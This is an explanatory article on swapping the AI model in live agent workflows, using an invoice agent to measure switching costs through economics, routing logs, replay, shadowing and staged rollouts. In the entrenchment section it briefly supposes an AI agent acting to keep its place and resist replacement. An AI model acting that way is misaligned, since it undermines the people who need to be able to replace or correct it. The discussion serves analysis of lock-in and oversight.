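# Swapping the AI model in live agent workflows to measure switching costs

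## What is being swapped, and what counts as a switching cost?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools (such as a database query, an email account or a payment system) and using the results to decide what to do next. Organizations use agents for recurring work such as answering customers, reviewing code and processing paperwork, and many of them rent the underlying model from an outside provider. They may have reason to switch models if the provider retires the current one, raises its price or has an outage, or if a rival releases a better one. In a swap drill, an organization deliberately replaces the model for a while and records what breaks, what the repairs cost and how long recovery takes. The model already in service is the incumbent model, and the one that takes over is the replacement model.

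An organization runs a drill to learn how dependent it is on the incumbent, meaning how much it would lose, and for how long, if the incumbent went away. What the organization swaps and which costs it counts determine how much it can learn.

### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company receives a few thousand supplier invoices a month. An agent opens each one, picks out the supplier, the amount and the purchase order number, looks up the order in the accounting system, checks that the warehouse recorded the delivery, and drafts a ledger entry. If everything matches and the amount is under a set limit, the agent schedules the payment. Otherwise it writes a short note and passes the invoice to a clerk.

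The model does the reading and the deciding. The harness is the software around it that turns a general model into this particular agent. It includes the written instructions, the tools, a memory file of notes on awkward suppliers, the rules for retrying a failed lookup, and the limit on payments. The workflow includes both the model and the harness, along with the clerks who handle exceptions and the manager who signs off the big payments.

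A raw swap changes the model and nothing else. The harness stays the same, but the agent behaves differently. The new model may apply the rule about small freight surcharges more strictly and send the clerks three times as many invoices. It may write dates in a format that the accounting system rejects. Worse, it may schedule payments that the old model would have held back, and nobody notices because no queue gets longer. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that a company cannot assume a new model will react to a prompt as the old one did, even when both come from the same provider. His example was a pricing agent that cuts a price and sells 10,000 units before anyone expects it.

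In a retuned swap, engineers first adapt the prompts, tools and memory to the replacement. How much work that is depends on how the company built the agent. Kimberly Bloomston, chief product and technology officer at the software company 6sense, gave IT Brew a list of the parts that are hardest to move, and each has a counterpart in the invoice agent:

- A fine-tuned model is one that the company has trained further on its own past invoices. With a new base model, the training starts again.
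- Embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text, and the agent uses an index of them to find similar old invoices. A different embedding model produces numbers that do not match the old index. The embedding model is usually separate from the one that makes the decisions, though, so a swap of the deciding model alone can leave the index intact.
- Prompt scaffolding is the sediment of past repairs, such as a reminder to check the currency twice because the incumbent kept getting it wrong.
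- Evaluation history is the record of past test scores. It shows what is normal for the incumbent and nothing about the replacement.

The test cases themselves carry over to a new model quite well. Bloomston says her company's bank of test cases turns a model swap into "a regression test", a rerun of known cases to see what has got worse.

### The economists' definition

Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say in *Coordination and Lock-In* that a buyer faces a switching cost when they have made an investment specific to their current seller that they would have to duplicate for a new one. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives everyday examples such as moving a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up an airline's frequent-flyer scheme. For an agent, the switching cost is everything spent or lost in moving to a replacement model, apart from the difference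 in the models' prices. It includes engineering, lost output, extra human work and approvals.

Economists mostly study switches between firms. Farrell and Klemperer discuss switches between a single firm's products only in a footnote, with IBM's computers before the System/360 family as the example. These switches deserve more attention for agents, because a provider that replaces one of its models with a newer one can leave customers with the same prompts to repair as a move to another provider would.

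They also separate learning costs from transactional costs. A buyer incurs a learning cost once and can then switch back and forth without incurring it again, but a transactional cost recurs on the switch back. Retuning the invoice agent for a replacement is a learning cost, because engineers can keep the second set of prompts. A security review that restarts with every change of provider is a transactional cost. A drill switches to the replacement and back, so it can incur transactional costs twice. Its learning costs should mostly not recur in the next drill with the same replacement, at least until the workflow changes and the stored prompts go stale. The cost of a first drill is therefore a poor estimate of what every later swap will cost.

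In the simplest model in the survey, two identical sellers face costs of c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and a customer who has bought from one must pay s to move to the other. In the second period the rival can't profitably charge less than c₂, so the incumbent charges just under c₂ + s and keeps the customer, for a profit of almost s. Both sellers foresee this and bid the first-period price down to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free. Farrell and Klemperer warn that this result seldom holds under more realistic assumptions, and they judge that switching costs are on balance more likely to raise prices. Klemperer (1995), in *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, describes the seller's continuing choice between low prices that win market share and high prices that earn more from customers already locked in. Kjell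 Carlsson of the research firm Gartner told IT Brew that AI vendors usually subsidize the use of their tools. That fits the model's low first-period price, though vendors in a young industry have other reasons to price low.

Switching costs are rarely measured directly. They differ from customer to customer and are hard to observe, so economists typically infer them from purchases. Farrell and Klemperer cite one study that estimates the cost of changing breakfast cereal at $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the data, and another that estimates the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. Such inference is difficult because customers also stay with products they like. A swap drill measures switching costs directly, by making the switch and recording the costs.

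### Why the replacement does worse

The receipts still need sorting. Suppose the incumbent codes 97 invoices in 100 correctly and the replacement, dropped into the old harness, manages 88.

The incumbent may be better at this work. If so, the gap will last as long as the replacement is in use, even if the harness is changed. It should then be counted with the difference in price, as part of what the company gets for its money, and not as a switching cost.

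Or perhaps the company's engineers have spent a year fitting the workflow to the incumbent. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, pointed out that products which are alike before purchase can become different afterwards for this kind of reason. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, make the same observation about AI supply chains, noting that an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies can be costly to "transplant". A gap caused by fit closes once someone refits the workflow to the new model. If the retuned replacement reaches 95, seven of the nine missing points came from fit. The last two could reflect a weaker model or engineers who stopped tuning too early. To find out which, the company would have to give both models equal hours of tuning in a harness built for neither.

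Separately, a company's staff may have lost the ability to do the work by hand. The clerks who used to process every invoice may have left or forgotten how to handle the odd cases. Swapping models reveals little of this loss, because the replacement does the work the clerks no longer can. A week with no agent at all would reveal it. Switching cost and dependence are therefore different quantities, and how to combine them is a later question. A company whose clerks can still clear the backlog can live with a slow and expensive swap, but one whose clerks cannot is exposed if both models are unavailable together, even if its switching cost is low.

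### The threat to replace

The switching cost matters most to whoever directs the agent and is unhappy with it. A threat to replace an agent is credible only if replacing it costs less than keeping it, so a higher switching cost means that person will tolerate a larger fault. Suppose the invoice agent starts approving duplicate invoices, which loses the company $3,000 a month, or $36,000 over the year it plans ahead. The company will replace the agent if a swap costs $20,000, but will put up with the duplicates if it costs $60,000. In the second case, a provider that can do the same calculation has little reason to hurry with a fix.

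Economists have studied the same problem in people. In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argued that managers invest a firm's money in assets that are worth more under them than under anyone else, so that dismissing them becomes expensive. Their examples include a secretary who designs a filing system that nobody else can follow, and a railroad head who spends spare cash on more railroad when a dividend would be better for shareholders.

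In their model, the firm is worth a·B(I) − p·I under the incumbent manager, where I is the investment, p is its unit cost, a is the manager's ability to run that kind of asset, and B(I) rises with I at a decreasing rate. The best available successor has a lower ability, b, and cannot sell the asset off. Once the firm has spent the money, the cost no longer affects the comparison, so keeping the manager is worth (a − b)·B(I) more than replacing him. This gap grows with every dollar invested. Because the manager bargains for pay out of the gap and owns only a small share of the firm, he invests more than the amount that maximizes the firm's value. As an invented example, suppose a is 1, b is 0.8, p is 1 and B(I) is 2√I, and the manager owns a tenth of the shares and captures half of any widening of the gap. The firm's value, before his pay, peaks at 1 when I is 1. The manager chooses an I of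 3.61, which cuts the value to 0.19 and raises the gap that protects him from 0.40 to 0.76.

A good part of this argument holds even without the manager's self-interest, because the gap between the incumbent and a replacement widens with the investment, whoever made it and for whatever reason. Engineers add a line to the prompt to suit the incumbent model, and the incumbent fills the memory file with abbreviations that it interprets reliably and another model may not. The company ends up with the equivalent of the secretary's filing system, even though nobody set out to make the model hard to replace. But there is no longer a reason to expect too much investment, because an agent with no stake in staying does not push spending beyond the useful point or bargain for a salary. An agent that did act to keep its place would bring much of the original argument back. Otherwise, people do the bargaining.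 The provider can raise its prices to capture the gap, and an engineer who alone understands the prompts is in the secretary's position. Shleifer and Vishny say that their model covers anyone who values their job.

Whose money is at stake also matters. In the older literature they discuss, a party that invests its own money in a relationship holds back for fear of later exploitation, while managers overinvest because they spend the shareholders' money. A company that tunes an agent spends its own money and so ought to be wary, but the people inside it who make the investment are often not the ones who will pay for a later switch. In IT Brew, Carlsson describes people all over an organization starting agents because it is easy and cheap, and the organization then having to support them.

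The analogy is weakest on irreversibility. In the 1989 argument, a specialized plant entrenches a manager, but hired workers do not, because a successor can dismiss them. A prompt is more like the workers, since an engineer can rewrite it in an afternoon, and a fine-tuned model is more like the plant. How entrenched an agent is remains an empirical question for each agent, which is perhaps the best reason to run a drill.

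Not all entrenchment is wasteful. Shleifer and Vishny accept that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm. Similarly, a company that refused all model-specific tuning could switch models more easily but would run a worse agent. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* argues that the best contract can include entrenchment, because a manager who is hard to remove can trust a promise of deferred pay. That argument doesn't seem to apply to AI models, since they aren't paid.

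### Lock-in and monitoring

A high switching cost may also make a customer monitor its vendor less closely. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, formally model how this could happen. A vendor decides how open to inspection its AI system will be and how much to spend on reducing harm. A customer adopts the system and decides how much to monitor it. Monitoring yields evidence, which lets the customer recover a fraction δ of its losses. The switching cost s shrinks that fraction to δ/(1 + s), since a complaint carries less weight when the customer cannot leave. The customer then gains less from evidence, so it collects less. Penalties depend on evidence, so the vendor expects fewer of them and spends less on reducing harm, while still meeting the documentation standard it needs to make the sale.

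In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing. With s at 9, the customer hardly monitors (0.03 on the model's scale) and the probability of harm is 0.37. With s at 1, monitoring rises to 0.10 and the probability falls to 0.27. Adding a strong independent audit reduces it to zero, and the model implies that a strong enough audit does this at any level of lock-in.

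Burnat and Davidson call their numbers illustrative, and their model has one vendor, no passage of time and a switching cost fixed from outside. More seriously, they assume the division by 1 + s, so they build in the link between lock-in and monitoring and derive only its consequences. Monitoring in the model is also useful only for supporting a claim against the vendor. The invoice company checks payments to stop the wrong ones before the money leaves, and that reason remains under lock-in and may even become stronger. The model is best taken as a precise hypothesis. Burnat and Davidson suggest testing it on companies that change provider, with proxies for lock-in such as provider-specific tool wrappers and the portability of prompts. A drill could measure lock-in more directly, although a cost in dollars would still need converting into s, which is a pure number.

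### Four reasons to swap

Companies that swap models to upgrade choose when to switch, retune beforehand and keep the new model only if it does better. The switching cost is counted in the project's overall budget, not separately. Companies also tend to upgrade where they expect the gain to outweigh the trouble, so a record of past upgrades will underrepresent the workflows that are hardest to move.

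A swap to save money is similar, except that the company will accept slightly worse work. Often the company moves only the easy requests, using routing, which sends each request to one of several models by a rule or a learned prediction. For example, it can send tidy invoices from regular suppliers to a cheap model and leave the rest with the incumbent.

An outage forces an unplanned swap. Fallback sends a request to a second model when the first fails, refuses or is unavailable, and unless someone has prepared for this in advance, the result is a raw swap. The fallback succeeds if invoices are still processed until the incumbent returns. The swap may happen halfway through an invoice, which creates a handoff, the point at which one model continues work that another began.

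A company that wants to measure its dependence on a model swaps it to find the switching cost, so the replacement need not be better or cheaper. A swap that goes badly is as informative as one that goes well. The company chooses the date for safety, but if it prepares too thoroughly, the result will reflect its preparations rather than its dependence. It can begin with a shadow deployment, in which the replacement works on copies of live invoices while the harness blocks its payments and messages. This shows which invoices the replacement would have sent to the clerks, but not how long the clerks would have taken to handle them.

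## What can routing and fallback records tell an organization?

Many companies already switch between models during normal operation, through routing and fallback, and every switch leaves a record. A company can use these records to learn something about how replaceable its incumbent model is, but the obvious way of reading them can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### How a request reaches a second model

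The invoice agent calls one provider's model directly. To use two providers, the company would first install a gateway, which converts requests from one format into the format each provider expects. For example, Switchyard, a routing library from NVIDIA, lets an agent that uses OpenAI's message format call an Anthropic model. A gateway removes one part of the switching cost, the work of reconnecting the software, but the prompts are still written to suit the incumbent model.

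A router chooses between the models using written rules or, in a learned router, a small classifier that predicts which model a request needs. A cascade instead tries the cheap model first, has a scorer check the answer, and escalates to a stronger model if the scorer rejects it. Bhavsar's *How to Reduce Agent Cost by Model Routing* points out that the scorer lowers quality when it approves weak answers and raises costs when it rejects good ones.

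The gateway falls back to another model when the first one returns an error or times out. A refusal can also trigger the fallback, but it is harder to detect because it may arrive as an ordinary reply.

Later work on routing and cascades followed the pattern of two systems, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM. FrugalGPT, a cascade from Stanford in 2023, matched the quality of OpenAI's GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost on its own benchmarks, according to Bhavsar. RouteLLM, a router trained on human preferences between answers, cut costs by a factor of up to 3.66 while keeping 95% of GPT-4's quality on a test of conversation, though its advantage shrank on harder tests. Both systems chose a model for a complete question, but an agent makes many calls in a single task, and a poor choice of model early on may cause problems several steps later.

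### Routing inside an agent

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TwinRouterBench*, built a benchmark for this harder case. They began with 520 tasks that a strong model had completed. In the multi-step tasks, they put a cheaper model in at one step, ran the task to the end, and kept the cheaper model if the task still passed in no more steps than before. They then moved on to the next step. This gave them 970 steps, each labelled with the cheapest of four tiers of model that could handle it. Each trial was in effect a raw swap at a single step. A strong model had already solved every task, so the labels can't show which work a cheaper model does better.

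They also ran routers live on 100 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that check each fix. A router trained on the labels fixed 75 bugs for $25.66 in model fees. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working alone, fixed 74 for $54.73. The router cost less than half as much, but a difference of one bug is too small to show that either fixes more bugs. All 100 bugs came from two Python projects and were not a random sample. The label-trained router also builds on one from Commonstack AI, which hosts the benchmark's code.

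An untrained, rule-based version of the same router fixed 73 bugs for $172.56, more than three times the cost of using no router. Caching may be part of the reason. Providers charge much less for text that a model has processed in the past few minutes, so a model that joins halfway through has to process the whole history at the higher rate. The offline labels had this router failing 39 of 40 software tasks, yet it fixed most of the live ones. The two sets of tasks were different, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that offline labels are a poor predictor of live performance.

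A test of a cascade shows more directly what a routing record leaves out. Tangedipalli and Singh (2026), in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, ran 145 agent tasks through Switchyard for LangChain, the company whose agent software they were testing. Every task started on a small NVIDIA model, and a judge model read each completed turn. Two bad verdicts in a row moved the task to Claude Opus 4.8 for good. They ran each model alone on the same tasks as well:

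| Set-up | Tasks correct | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Cascade | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Small model alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

In the cascade, the small model handled 93% of the calls. Opus alone scored 6 points higher than the cascade, and the cascade's 2.3-point lead over the small model was smaller than the 2.7 points by which runs differed anyway. These comparisons required running each model alone, and routing logs don't contain such runs. A company with only the logs might wrongly conclude that it barely needed Opus, or that Opus was succeeding on the other 7% of calls where the small model would have failed.

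### Why the cheaper model looks better

For each request, a routing log typically records the model chosen, the cost, the time taken and some sign of how the task ended. It doesn't record how the other model would have done, which matters mainly because routers are designed not to choose at random.

Suppose the invoice company's router sends the easy 70% of invoices to a cheap model, B, and the hard 30% to the incumbent, A. B succeeds on 95% of the easy invoices, and A succeeds on 80% of the hard ones. B would succeed on only half of the hard invoices, but nobody at the company knows that.

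| | Share of invoices | Model used | Success in the logs | B's success if it did them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | B | 95% | 95% |
| Hard | 30% | A | 80% | 50% |

The logs correctly show success rates of 95% for B and 80% for A, but B handled the easy invoices and A the hard ones. A manager who compares only those rates may well decide that the company could drop A immediately and even gain by it. Because B would succeed on only 50% of the hard invoices, total success would fall from 90.5% (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%) to 81.5% (0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%). Failures would nearly double, from 95 to 185 per thousand invoices.

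*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) warns of this mistake. The manager needs the average result if every request had gone to one model, which the paper writes as E[Y(a)] for a model a. For B it is 81.5%. The 95% in the log averages only the invoices that the router predicted B could handle. A cascade distorts the comparison in the same direction, because the expensive model receives only the tasks on which the cheap one has already done poorly.

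Statistical methods can correct for some of this. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) took 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered and simulated a log by keeping one model's result for each prompt, with a higher chance of keeping models that had done well on it. A router trained on this log without correction scored 66.9. Routers trained with different corrections scored between 83 and 85, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on every model's results.

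That recovery depends on two conditions. The log must include whatever guided the choice of model. This fails if a clerk forwards messy-looking invoices to A without noting why. Every model must also have had some chance of receiving every kind of request, as it did in the simulation. At the invoice company, B has never received a hard invoice, so no correction can estimate its success on them without guessing that hard invoices resemble easy ones.

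### Assigning a few requests at random

The company can get the missing evidence by assigning a small share of requests to models at random. If it processes 10,000 invoices in a quarter, the gateway might select 5% of them at random and send each to A or B with equal probability, regardless of the router's choice. B then gets about 250 invoices, of which 175 are easy and 75 hard, and succeeds on about 204, or 81.5%, give or take 5 points. If A would succeed on 97% of easy invoices, its success rate on its own 250 would be about 92%. This reverses the earlier ranking of the two models and gives the correct one.

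B gets about 22 hard invoices wrong that A would have got right, so the company will want a clerk to check this batch. The company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of mistakes by sending B only hard invoices, 75 of them picked at random from all the hard ones. The logs already show B's record on easy invoices. Combining the two results narrows the margin of error on B's overall success rate from about 4.8 percentage points to about 3.4.

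In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove a version of this under stated assumptions. A small randomized experiment, plus the ability to rerun each model on stored inputs, is enough to estimate how good each model is. Ordinary logs can make the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment. In practice, a very small experiment can still do worse than a biased log. In one of their tests, on news summaries, models chosen using 2,000 log entries fell short of the best by 0.0128 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomized results alone, the shortfall was 0.0170, and it took 200 to do slightly better than the logs, at 0.0121. Their simulated users tried each model occasionally, which makes those logs more useful than the invoice company's.

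The proof covers models that answer once, not agents, whose steps affect one another. A company testing agents should therefore randomize whole tasks, keeping one model from start to finish. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, tested a two-step agent in which one model plans and another searches for the answer. The agent got 74.8% of questions right with a small, cheap planner and Claude Opus as the searcher, against about 73% with Opus in both roles. As a planner, Opus tended to answer the question itself and skip the search. A gap that small could be luck, but the planner's effect on the search is a good reason not to grade each model on its own steps. The company also can't splice one model's logged steps into another's run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) changed models early in a coding task, and only 3% to 8% of the logged steps that followed still applied.

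Some routers make random choices to keep learning. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that learns only from the result of the model it picked. Several of the training methods tested for it add deliberate exploration, and one occasionally picks a model at random. A company that uses such a method already has a small randomized experiment in its logs, provided the gateway marks which choices were random.

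### An answer from the fallback is not finished work

A fallback record's usefulness depends on what triggered the fallback. Timeouts tend to occur on long tasks, and refusals occur on tasks the first model rejects, so both give the second model an unusual mix of work. Outages don't depend on which invoices are in the queue, so the second model receives roughly the normal mix for that time of day. Of the records a company collects incidentally, those from outages come closest to random assignment. Tasks already under way when the first model failed are best excluded, since changing models mid-task can itself lower quality.

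Companies often lose this evidence because they record only whether the second model replied. If A is down for an afternoon and B processes all 400 invoices that arrive, the gateway will log no interruption. That log shows availability, meaning that a second model answers, but not substitutability, meaning that the work is still done well. On the figures above, B would get 74 of the 400 invoices wrong, compared with 38 under the usual arrangement. The company would discover the 36 additional errors only if somebody checked the afternoon's invoices or a supplier complained weeks later.

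A company whose fallback has only handled a few stray errors at a time doesn't know whether that fallback would survive the load of a full outage. In one test in *ContinuityBench* (2026), the main provider failed and 100 simultaneous requests moved to a fallback provider. The paper's example is a free account limited to 15 requests a minute. The provider accepted a handful of requests and rejected the rest, which all waited exactly two seconds and retried together. This repeated until the gateway software crashed. The remedy is to add a random delay to each retry so that the requests spread out. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes the episode in such similar terms that the two accounts probably shouldn't count as separate evidence.

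### When several providers fail together

A second provider doesn't help if it fails at the same time as the first. On 3 September 2026, users of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all reported trouble within about half an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Anthropic reported elevated errors on three versions of its Opus model at once, including for companies that use them through its API, so a fallback from one version to another might not have helped. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems, which it blamed on the failures at Grok and Claude.

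The overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok don't prove that the services share a hidden dependency, such as a common cloud or network supplier. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, and Grok's developer xAI blamed a computing centre in Memphis, according to ChannelNews' *AI Outage*. ChannelNews also reports that Grok's trouble started about an hour and a half before ChatGPT's, which fits poorly with a single cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the overlap was a coincidence or the result of a dependency that nobody has identified.

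Whether two providers fail independently matters a lot to a company choosing a fallback. Suppose each is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, that rises to about nine and a half hours. The company's own logs will rarely cover enough joint outages to tell the two cases apart, so it has to ask the providers which data centres and network suppliers they use.

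## How is a replacement agent tested beside a live one?

Routing and fallback records cover only the requests that reached the second model. To see how a replacement would handle the whole workflow, a company has to test it deliberately, and the safest way is in stages. *How to Roll Out a New LLM Model Version Safely* recommends first testing the rollback to the old model, then trying the replacement on the company's own test cases, then on copies of live requests, and then on a small share of live traffic. Those stages suit an upgrade, but a drill meant to measure dependence adds another, in which the replacement runs the entire workflow for a fixed period before the old model returns.

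### Replaying old work

In a replay, the replacement works through invoices that the company has already dealt with, and someone compares its entries with those the company finally booked. Adaptive, which makes accounting software for builders, tests proposed changes to its agents by replaying a fixed set of about 4,000 bills. Adaptive's *No Blind Spots* reports that a run takes about eight hours, so the invoice company could replay a month of work overnight. The replay would show which date formats the accounting system rejects, how often the replacement picks the wrong supplier, and what each invoice costs in model fees. The company would mainly spend money on those fees and time on assembling the test set.

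If the agent's tools are still connected, a replay can repeat real actions, so replaying March's invoices could pay the suppliers twice. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system for recording and replaying agent runs, and reports that its own replay mode had this fault. The mode supplied the model's stored answers but not the tools' stored results, so a replayed agent tried to open a real network connection to the machine in the recording.

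Recorded work also goes out of date. Suppose the incumbent held back an invoice in March because the warehouse hadn't recorded the delivery. By June the warehouse has recorded it, so a replacement that replays the invoice against the live system finds the delivery and schedules the payment. The scorer marks this as an error, although the June data supports the decision.

Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026) describe how they test agents at the delivery company DoorDash in *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*. If a tool reads settled facts, such as last month's sales, they set the test's clock to the original date. If it reads something that changes, such as a delivery status, they replay the exact data it originally returned. If it writes data, they load a known starting record, let the agent act, and grade the resulting record instead of the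 agent's message. They acknowledge that a call to a tool outside the set prepared for that task reaches live data without any warning, and the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer. If the company chose which tools to prepare by watching the incumbent, the replacement is more likely to call an unprepared tool, and the resulting errors will look like a switching cost.

### Shadowing live work

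In a shadow deployment, the replacement agent receives copies of today's invoices, including suppliers and layouts that no stored set contains. *Shadow mode deployments* (2020), an early first-hand account, describes simple text classifiers that decided when to send customers an automated answer. The team had trained them on old conversations and doubted that they would work on new ones. It ran them on live conversations without sending the answers, and had staff judge a sample of the decisions. Within days, the team knew how accurate the classifiers were.

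Adaptive does the same with invoice agents. Each supplier email goes to both the live system and the shadow system. The shadow works on a copy of the customer database that Adaptive deletes and remakes every night, and it can't write to customers' QuickBooks accounts or send notifications. Accounting experts judge the cases where the two disagree. Their judgment matters because the live system may be the one that is wrong. Shadowing adds a second set of model fees and takes up the experts' time.

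An agent acts while it works, so a shadow agent with even one unblocked tool could send a real payment. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing*, a general software guide, lists "zero impact to production" among the method's advantages, which is plausible when the only thing to suppress is a reply.

The smaller the difference a company needs to detect, the longer the shadow run should be. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes software that must complete a shadow run of five tasks before it reorganizes a team of agents. The new arrangement works silently beside the old one and takes over only if it succeeds at least as often and is either faster or exposes less sensitive data. Five tasks would be far too few to test a change of model. If the two models' mistakes are independent, a replacement that is 88% accurate on invoices has about a 58% chance of doing at least as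 well on five of them as an incumbent that is 97% accurate.

A shadow agent can't exchange messages with suppliers or colleagues, however long it runs. If an invoice arrives with no order number, the replacement may write to the supplier to ask for it. The harness blocks the message, because otherwise the supplier would get two emails about one invoice. The question goes unanswered and the run stalls. The company could pass along whatever the supplier told the incumbent, but the incumbent may have asked something else, or nothing. It could also have another model play the supplier, but then the result depends on how well that model imitates a busy accounts office. Because the replacement doesn't work with the clerks either, the company can't tell whether they would have understood its notes.

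### When the replacement takes a different step

The missing replies are one example of a wider problem. An agent's action changes what it sees next, so once the replacement acts differently from the incumbent, the company has no record of what would have followed.

A replacement agent can diverge from the live one quickly. In the coding experiments mentioned earlier, Gonuguntla restarted recorded tasks partway through, sometimes with a different model and sometimes with the same one as a control. When a different model took over early, its first action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of runs. When the same model resumed its own work, its first action still differed in 35% of runs for one model and 6% for the other, even on settings meant to remove randomness. A company should therefore run a second copy of the incumbent beside the live one to measure how often they disagree when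 the model hasn't changed.

For example, a supplier bills the invoice company $8,400 for pumps against an order for $8,000. The incumbent looks up the order, checks the delivery, and passes the invoice to a clerk with a note about the extra $400. The replacement looks up the same order, then searches for others and finds one for $400 of fittings. It concludes that the invoice covers both orders and tries to enter it against them and schedule the payment. But the supplier billed the fittings last month, so that order is closed, and the accounting system rejects entries against closed orders. On the live system, the replacement would have read the rejection and sent the invoice to a clerk, as the incumbent did.

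There are four common ways to test the replacement on this invoice, and they produce four different records:

| Method | How it works | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step scoring | At each point on the incumbent's path, the replacement proposes an action, then the test continues with the incumbent's action | One mismatch at the second step, then agreement to refer the invoice |
| Read-only tools | The replacement can look things up, but the harness refuses every write | An attempted entry against two orders, then an error that the live system would not have given |
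| Simulated writes | The harness confirms every write and changes nothing | A payment of $8,400, including $400 for fittings already billed |
| Separate copy | The replacement works on a copy of the accounting system | A rejected entry, then a referral to a clerk |

Only the copy reproduces what would have happened. Step-by-step scoring reaches the right result only because the test puts the replacement back on the incumbent's path. It requires the fewest resources, little more than a log, but it measures how closely the replacement resembles the incumbent. Gonuguntla tested a related shortcut that predicted the result of each switch from the second model's own earlier run at the same task. The shortcut was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real result was a success. Guessing failure every time would have been right in two of them. Her models were small and solved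 almost none of the tasks, so these cases are only weak evidence against the shortcut.

Read-only tools give a faithful record of the replacement agent's behaviour until it first tries to write data. Having that write refused changes what the agent does next. It may retry, or decide that the accounting system is down and refer everything to a clerk, so the company should ignore whatever it does after the refusal.

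Simulated writes let the run finish, but the simulation has to behave like the real system. A simple one won't enforce the rule on closed orders, and an agent that checks the ledger afterwards won't find its own entry. Engineers can add these behaviors one at a time, but the work keeps growing. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning the simulation from logs instead, by training a model to predict how the environment would respond to a new agent. For the pump invoice, that model would have to learn the closed-order rule from logs in which the incumbent may never have broken it.

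Copy-on-write makes it possible to copy a database quickly and with little extra storage, because the copy shares all its data with the original and stores only what changes. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports copying a 3.6 GB shop database in 0.054 seconds this way, compared with 4.8 seconds without it, and the extra storage fell from 3.67 GiB to 0.11 MiB. Programs that keep a long session open are harder to copy, because restoring their files still means restarting the program. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) argues for copying the running session instead.

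The remaining obstacle is the systems the company doesn't own, such as the bank and the supplier's inbox. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that quickly restores an agent's workspace to an earlier state, but notes that this doesn't undo changes on remote systems. It suggests having remote services support reversible transactions, holding outputs before they take effect, or cancelling one action with another. The invoice company could hold each day's payments until evening and reverse a mistaken ledger entry with a correcting one. *AgileLog* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for data streams, in which each agent writes to its own copy and its writes can be checked before they reach the original.

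### Giving the replacement a small share of live work

In the next stage the replacement handles some real invoices, so suppliers answer its emails and clerks read its notes. The best-developed way to do this safely comes from chaos engineering, the deliberate injection of faults into running systems. Netflix engineers built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, so that their colleagues would design services to survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes the method behind it. The engineers choose a measure of normal output, which at Netflix is the number of videos that start each second. They predict that this measure will stay steady, introduce a fault for one group of users, and try to disprove the prediction by comparing that group with an untouched one.

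*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment on the Netflix service that stores where each viewer stopped watching. Netflix's platform makes the service fail for a random 1% of users, compares them with another random 1%, and checks that both groups can still start videos. Experiments run only on weekdays from nine to five, stop automatically if too many customers are affected, and together affect at most 5% of traffic in any region.

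The invoice company can use most of this, including the untouched group. *Shadow mode deployments* points out that teams often say "experiment" when they mean a staged rollout, in which they raise the new system's share as long as nothing breaks. This limits the damage but doesn't compare the two models.

The company can't expect warnings as quickly as a video service gets them. A video that fails to start shows up within seconds, whereas a supplier may take weeks to notice a wrong payment. Rejected entries and growing queues can trigger an automatic stop, but somebody has to check the day's payments before the bank sends them. To roll back, the gateway can send the next invoice to the incumbent within moments, but it can't retrieve money that has already left.

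Netflix also found that error counts could be misleading. A single faulty device could fail repeatedly and make its whole group look bad, so the engineers had to raise the threshold for an automatic stop substantially. An agent that retries one stuck invoice forty times would have the same effect, which is a reason to count failed invoices rather than failed calls. The total also barely changes when a fault affects very few users, such as the owners of a rare brand of television that can't play anything. The engineers could have put more of those televisions in the test, but were reluctant to expose their owners to more failures. The invoice company must likewise decide whether to include more invoices from its three suppliers who bill in yen.

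### Replacing the incumbent for a fixed period

Testing a replacement on a small share of the work reveals little about whether staff can handle the cases it would refer to them at full volume. Suppose the company receives 3,000 invoices a month, the incumbent refers 10% of them to clerks, and the replacement refers 30%. If the replacement handles 5% of the invoices, the clerks get 30 extra a month, about one or two each working day. If it handles all of them, the clerks get 600 extra, about 30 a day. At ten minutes each, those take about five hours a day, and the company may not have anyone to do the work.

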